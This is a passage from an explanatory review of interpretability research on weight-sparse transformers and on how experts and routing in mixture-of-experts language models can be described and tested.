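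*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses an automated method to describe single weights. The method found meaningful descriptions for up to 20 to 30 percent of the nonzero weights that strongly affect a sparse model's predictions, compared with 0 to 3 percent in dense models.

For a given total size, a model with fewer nonzero weights has smaller circuits, which makes it easier to interpret, but it predicts text less well. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improves both interpretability and prediction, but the researchers couldn't achieve this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge.

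### Why sparsity isn't modularity

Modularity and sparsity are different properties of a weight matrix. Suppose a matrix connects 1,000 neurons to another 1,000, giving a million weights. Dividing the neurons into four equal groups and keeping only the connections inside each group leaves 250,000 weights. The matrix is then modular but not very sparse, and each group could be as hard to read as a small dense network. Keeping 10,000 weights at random instead makes the matrix much sparser, with only about ten connections per neuron, but it isn't modular because no division into four equal groups comes close to separating the neurons.

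Each small circuit in a weight-sparse model explains one behaviour. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether the whole model divides into weakly connected parts or whether one part does the same job in several tasks. Even the main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, got readable neurons and small circuits by limiting activations alone, without penalizing connections between groups or needing to divide the model into modules. Each MLP layer in their small language model has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active for a token. A judge model used short descriptions of neurons to predict when they would fire and was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing.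 For 14 of 15 predictions, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to recover at least 95 percent of the correct word's probability, and the median was 12.

Sparsity can also help when a task has only one module. When Soligo and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong, the penalty produced a single sparse network. It still had strong connections to the opponent's position, which the agent had learned to rely on because the opponent follows the ball. Agents they then trained without this input performed only slightly worse and no longer depended on how the opponent plays.

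### From sparse models to dense ones

Most language models are dense, so Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to imitate a dense one. *Bridges* before each attention and MLP layer translate activations between the two models. Training rewards accurate translations and also tests combinations in which one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest. If a bridge works well, the combined model should make the same predictions as the dense model.

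The researchers then changed one understandable number in a sparse model and used a bridge to carry the change to the dense model. Changing the signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to use the other type. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that researchers can use the sparse models to find useful changes to the dense one, but they don't show that both use the same steps.

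There is some reason to expect that training a network to form modules changes how it computes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention in existing models sparse. In GPT-2, the important attention patterns before and after this training overlapped more than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent. The paper treats this as a success because it aims to reorganise the computation into something simpler, but it is a problem for someone who wants to explain the original model.

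### When a small circuit isn't the model's circuit

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiments on three simple language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, but the circuits didn't always reflect what the full model does.

In one test, a circuit had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", a task the model had no reason to learn because the result makes no sense as English. The search still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95 percent right, compared with about ten nodes for choosing "he" or "she". In other circuits, a neuron or channel responded to one thing in the complete model and to another after pruning.

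Drori also tested the circuits on new examples. A model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search for circuits used only pairs of one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The complete model got 81 percent of those cases right, so it must have been using a different method.

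Drori attributes the problem to the search for circuits rather than to sparse training. Drori's experiments mostly set unused activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but the circuit for choosing a pronoun then had about 100 nodes. The 16-fold reduction therefore needs to be checked with a stricter search.

### What can pass through the remaining links

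A network can also get a good modularity score for reasons that have little to do with modules. When Filan and colleagues penalised large weights, some networks had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained these networks because the score gave little information about the other neurons.

A network can have a high clusterability score and still have a lot of connection between its clusters. In Pythia-70m, only 3.4 percent of the squared weight crossed between the four clusters after training, but three quarters of all possible connections run between clusters. If the weights within each set are fairly even in size, a typical weight between clusters is about 11 percent as large as one inside them. Because there are three times as many weights between clusters, they make up about a quarter of the total connection strength.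 Béna and Goodman's small networks needed far stricter separation before their groups clearly specialised.

Reducing the number of connections also doesn't limit how much information each one can carry. In the digit-adding network, a single neuron could represent a 7 and a 5 as the number 75, and the adder could recover both digits from it. A penalty on the number of connections would favour this single signal over twenty separate ones, although the single signal would be harder to explain.

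Gao and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. They tried to replace every activation in a circuit with one of two values, so that an explanation would only need to cover when each activation is on or off. The results were noisy, but among models of the same total size, the replacement generally worked better in those with more nonzero weights. Making the weights sparser reduced the number of connections but seems to have made the exact value of each activation matter more.

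### The cost of training this way

Besides lowering accuracy, training networks to form modules can take more time and computation. Soligo and colleagues report that their method made training 17 percent longer, though the finished networks had about 90 percent fewer parameters. Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. Modern chips are fastest when they multiply large, regular grids of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent them from doing this efficiently. Gao and colleagues think that better software could help, but that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

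They therefore don't expect to build leading models this way, or to explain all of an existing one. They propose training sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, and then looking for the same patterns in larger models. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This would leave most of the dense model unexplained but take much less compute.

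## Experts in mixture-of-experts models as modules

Developers divide a mixture-of-experts model into parts before they train it. In each layer, many small MLPs, called experts, replace the one large MLP of an ordinary transformer. This design is now standard. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) notes that all of the top ten models with published architectures used it. If experts are good modules, many of the best models are already divided into modules.

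### How routing works

A small matrix, the router, turns a token's list of numbers, x, into one score for each expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs

g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. Experts outside the top k have a weight of zero.

Suppose four experts score 1.2, 3.0, −0.5 and 2.0, and the layer keeps two. It runs experts 2 and 4, with weights of e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 2 outputs (4, 0) and expert 4 outputs (0, 10), the layer adds about (2.9, 2.7) to the residual stream. Experts 1 and 3 don't run, which saves half the computation, and nothing inside them can affect this token in this layer. (Some models calculate the weights slightly differently.)

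Experts are natural candidates for modules because their boundaries are already known and experts in the same layer have no connections to each other. There are also far fewer experts than neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, has about a million expert neurons but only 1,024 experts, of which 128 run for any one token.

But developers choose the number and size of the experts to save computation, before the model has learned anything. There is no particular reason why a layer should need exactly 64 functions of equal size. If it needs more functions than it has experts, some experts must perform several. Although the experts are separate within a layer, they all write to the same residual stream, so the information passed from one layer's experts to the next layer's can still be complicated.

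### Neurons inside experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts are nevertheless a good level for explaining these models. They first compared the neurons in six mixture-of-experts models with those in six dense ones, using 58 concepts. Examples include whether a token is a verb, part of a code comment, or inside a fraction in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics.

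For each concept, they found the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept. They then trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone, with k ranging from 1 to 64. If one neuron does as well as 64, the concept isn't spread across many neurons. They measured success with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right and recall is the share of true cases it finds. They did this in every layer, and for every expert in the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best result for each concept.

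A single neuron in the best expert often scored nearly as well as a larger group, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. Total model size doesn't seem to explain this. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters for each token. Scores were also higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8.

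The comparison may exaggerate these differences. Herbst and colleagues started with up to 5,000 tokens per concept and evaluated each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average expert receives about 300 of these tokens, a quarter of which are held out for testing. The model has 6,144 experts, so the highest score from such small samples is probably partly luck. Sparser routing leaves fewer tokens per expert, so luck could also contribute to the trend with sparsity. The router's sorting may also make neurons look more selective, as inneratom-ai found.

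### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then described about 1,100 experts automatically. They measured an expert's activity on a token by the size of its output multiplied by its routing weight, because the router can choose an expert that adds almost nothing. A language model was given the 20 short passages in which the expert was most active, along with the words the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. A second model was given the label and 20 new passages, and had to decide which passages fitted the label. The expert was highly active in half of these passages, and the rest came from other experts in the same layer.

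Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9. Some of the roles are surprisingly narrow:

- An early expert in OLMoE-1B-7B handles chemical and biological word endings, such as "-amine".
- One in a middle layer of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B responds to conjunctions, and after "boots and" it promotes words such as "like".
- A late expert in OLMoE-1B-7B closes brackets in LaTeX.
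- Another completes the terminology of role-playing games.
- One in Qwen3-30B-A3B deals with the administrative geography of Iran.

To test whether the labels predict an expert's effect, the researchers generated new prompts from the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. For the role-playing expert, one prompt was "Drinking the blue elixir will restore 50", with "mana" as the expected word. They ranked the experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the score of the expected word. The labelled expert usually ranked first or among the top eight. The router did not choose the labelled expert for 80 percent of the prompts written for other experts.

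These figures are less impressive than they look. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. An average expert is inactive on 87.5 percent of tokens, so 80 percent is no better than one would expect without any label. The useful evidence is that the router consistently chose the expert on its own prompts. Nobody ablated the experts to see whether the model still predicted the expected words.

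One expert's label was too narrow. Of the expert's 20 passages, 11 contained "i.e.", and it was labeled as completing common abbreviations. It also completes words such as "jungle" and "Answers", so the second model found only 30 percent of the passages in which the expert was active. Many of the labels for early layers are also nearly interchangeable. Several experts in the first layers of OLMoE have labels about pieces of words inside proper nouns and technical terms, so a reader couldn't use the labels to predict which of these experts the router will choose.

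### One expert with several specialisations

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that most experts don't have a single job. Its *superposed specialisation hypothesis* is that each expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated subjects. The paper gives two reasons to expect this. First, subjects such as bruises and diodes rarely appear in the same text, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Second, training usually rewards the model for using all its experts equally, which can push similar tokens towards different experts.

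To test the hypothesis, they used features from sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for narrow subjects. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted their descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features should fall in one group if the expert has a single subject, and in about 17 if they are a random selection. The average was 11.3 groups in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE.

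Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections, but they cover much more than one narrow subject. The exact number depends on how finely the 50 groups divide meaning, since a broad but sensible subject such as medicine could cover several of them.

RouterInterp, a method for describing experts, starts with the *routing margin*, which is an expert's score minus the score it must exceed to be chosen. In the example with four experts, expert 4 scores 2.0, and the router would choose expert 1 instead if that score fell below 1.2, so expert 4's margin is 0.8. Suppose a feature adds 1.0 to expert 4's score and nothing to expert 1's. Without that feature, the margin would be −0.2 and the router would choose expert 1. The method uses gradients to estimate this effect for every feature and selects up to 45 features for each expert.

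For each feature, a language model then reads passages where the feature is active, some where the router chooses the expert and some where it doesn't. Comparing them helps the model identify what else the router's choice depends on. The model combines the results into one description, merging features that follow the same pattern and keeping unrelated uses separate.

Lasy and colleagues tested the descriptions on 15 passages that used the expert and 85 that didn't. They also tested labels that they made with the method from Herbst and colleagues, and a simple table of the 100 tokens that most often go to each expert. The table shows average F1 scores:

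| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Table of common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels from strongest outputs (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The labels' scores fall from above 0.8 to 0.31 in OLMoE partly because the test is different. When half the passages are positive, always answering "yes" scores 0.67. Suppose a label matches 80 percent of the positive passages and 20 percent of the negative ones. It scores 0.8 on 10 passages of each kind, but only 0.55 on 15 positive and 85 negative passages, where it matches 12 of the positives and 17 of the negatives.

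The remaining difference is probably due to the choice of passages and the scoring. Herbst and colleagues used passages where the expert had its strongest effects. Lasy and colleagues used ordinary passages and required a closer match to the description, and 19 percent of the labels for OLMoE experts scored zero because they were too narrow. Apparently, a label can accurately describe an expert's strongest outputs but not fit most of the tokens the expert handles.

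A one-line description of an expert is therefore likely to be incomplete. In gpt-oss-20b, one expert in layer 12 handles words for bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Its label might mention only one of these, and if it left out injuries, a search of the labels for experts on medicine could miss it.

Longer descriptions help only up to a point. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description but only 0.03 to the score. In gpt-oss-20b, even with the full descriptions, fewer than half of the passages selected were correct matches.

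The two studies' findings about neurons are compatible, because an expert could have one clean neuron for bruises and another for diodes and still need both in its description. The expert would then be a container for several small modules. If most of an expert's influence came from one of its jobs, a short label might be good enough for many purposes, but neither study measured this. RouterInterp also explains when the router chooses an expert, not what the expert does next. Lasy and colleagues suggest that apparently unrelated tokens might need the same kind of processing, in which case the expert would have only one job.

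### Topics, word forms or operations

Broad topics explain little of the routing in gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues compared 16 parts of the Pile, including scientific papers, legal documents and code. A few experts strongly preferred one source, but most received tokens from each source at or below that source's share of the collection. Lasy and colleagues also cite research in which removing half of a model's experts barely affected its ability to program, and in which ablating a few experts stopped it from refusing requests. Those results show that some experts matter more than others for a task, but the same experts may also do other work.

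Word forms affect the choice of experts more in early layers than in later ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in everyday text and in code. The first layer used many of the same experts for both, but later layers used increasingly different ones. Work by Ye and colleagues may explain why. A router with 32 experts computes 32 weighted sums, so it can respond to at most 32 directions in the residual stream. Ye and colleagues separated the directions that a router can respond to from the rest, and found that in the middle layers of six models they contained little information about the exact token or its language.

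Herbst and colleagues think that the best description of late experts is by operation, such as closing a bracket. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far an expert's tokens differed from the average for its layer, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. They did this separately for the tokens an expert received and the tokens it promoted:

| Expert in OLMoE-1B-7B | Received, 10 groups | Received, 5,000 groups | Promoted, 10 groups | Promoted, 5,000 groups |
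|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Role-playing games | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Parts of Asian and African names | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The bracket expert receives all kinds of tokens but promotes only a few, which fits the idea that it performs an operation. The role-playing expert has almost the same pattern, although its label is a topic. It mostly receives connecting words such as "and" and "of", and promotes game terms that might follow them. The names expert is selective mainly in which tokens it receives.

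Higher scores with 5,000 groups are weaker evidence than Herbst and colleagues suggest. Splitting a group into smaller ones can't reduce this kind of difference, so the score would tend to rise for an expert of any type. The size of the rise is more informative, but we would expect a large rise whether an expert specializes in an operation or a narrow topic.

Texts with similar content can be routed to different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick collected solutions that 60 models wrote to 30 competition mathematics problems, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60 percent of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. The way a solution is written therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the problem it solves, though all the texts were about mathematics.

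The researchers also found that the last layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to process a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The selection of experts began to differ once the model was writing its answer. Both Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues took their examples from existing text, so their descriptions may miss what experts do when a model writes.

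### Load balancing and shared experts

How much experts specialise by topic depends partly on a detail of training. Without some correction, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then learn faster and attract still more tokens. Uneven use is also slow, because different experts usually run on different chips. Most developers therefore add a *load-balancing loss*,

N(f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_N p_N),

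where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it.

Suppose there are four experts, each token goes to one of them, and each p equals the matching f. Even use gives a loss of 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1. If a document of computer code uses only experts 1 and 2, the loss for that document is 4 × 2 × 0.5² = 2, so training pushes the router to spread code over all four. But if the calculation also includes an equally long legal document that uses only experts 3 and 4, overall use is even and the loss is 1, so the experts can specialise without a penalty.

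Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, found that common training software calculated the loss separately on small parts of each training batch, which often contained only a few documents on similar subjects. They compared this method with calculating the loss over the whole batch, in models with up to 43 billion parameters. Experts clearly specialised by topic only when the loss covered the whole batch, which also made the models better at predicting text. A small random sample from the whole batch worked almost as well, so the variety of the text mattered more than the amount.

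Two models with the same experts can therefore divide their work quite differently. *EMO* (2026) changes the routing more directly by making all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. It reports groups of experts that match topics, with no loss of general performance.

Some models also have *shared experts*, which run on every token. They are meant to handle what all text has in common so that the other experts can specialise. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Specialization* that this doesn't fully work. In three models, groups of two to five ordinary experts per layer took up to 70 percent of the routing weight across nine areas of exam questions. Common words such as "the", "in" and "which" tended to go to these groups, while technical terms went to many different experts. The 70 percent figure came from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two shared experts.

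The researchers mostly recorded routing at the last token of each question, and exam questions on different subjects may end similarly, so the figure could be lower for other text. When they blocked one layer's group in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent. They didn't compare this with blocking other experts, and the model often gave no answer. The test therefore shows that the group is necessary but doesn't show what it does.

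### Attention and combinations of experts

Even a perfect description of every expert would leave out the attention heads, because in most of these models only the MLP layers have experts. All the attention heads run on every token. When "apple" goes to different experts in a recipe and in a program, attention must have brought in information from other tokens to distinguish the two uses. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that explaining why experts specialise is at least as hard as explaining the residual stream that the router takes as input.

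Descriptions of single experts also leave out how experts work together. OLMoE chooses 8 of 64 experts in each layer, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations. If one expert handles both bruises and diodes, the other seven chosen experts may help determine which of these functions matters for a particular token.

Ye and colleagues propose explaining the *path* a token takes through the layers instead of each expert separately. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they followed 500 colons and recorded the highest-scoring expert in each of the 48 layers. Colons took visibly different paths in Python type annotations, in times of day and when introducing something, although the token was the same. In gpt-oss-20b, they grouped tokens that shared a path through nine middle layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with similar meanings, and another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and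 fat in three languages.

These groups are easier to name than most experts, but there are far more of them. With 32 experts per layer, nine layers allow 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, paths, even counting only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, while gpt-oss-20b runs four. Ye and colleagues haven't yet tested how changing a path affects the model's output. So far, a path identifies a kind of token but doesn't explain what the nine experts compute or what the attention heads between them contribute.
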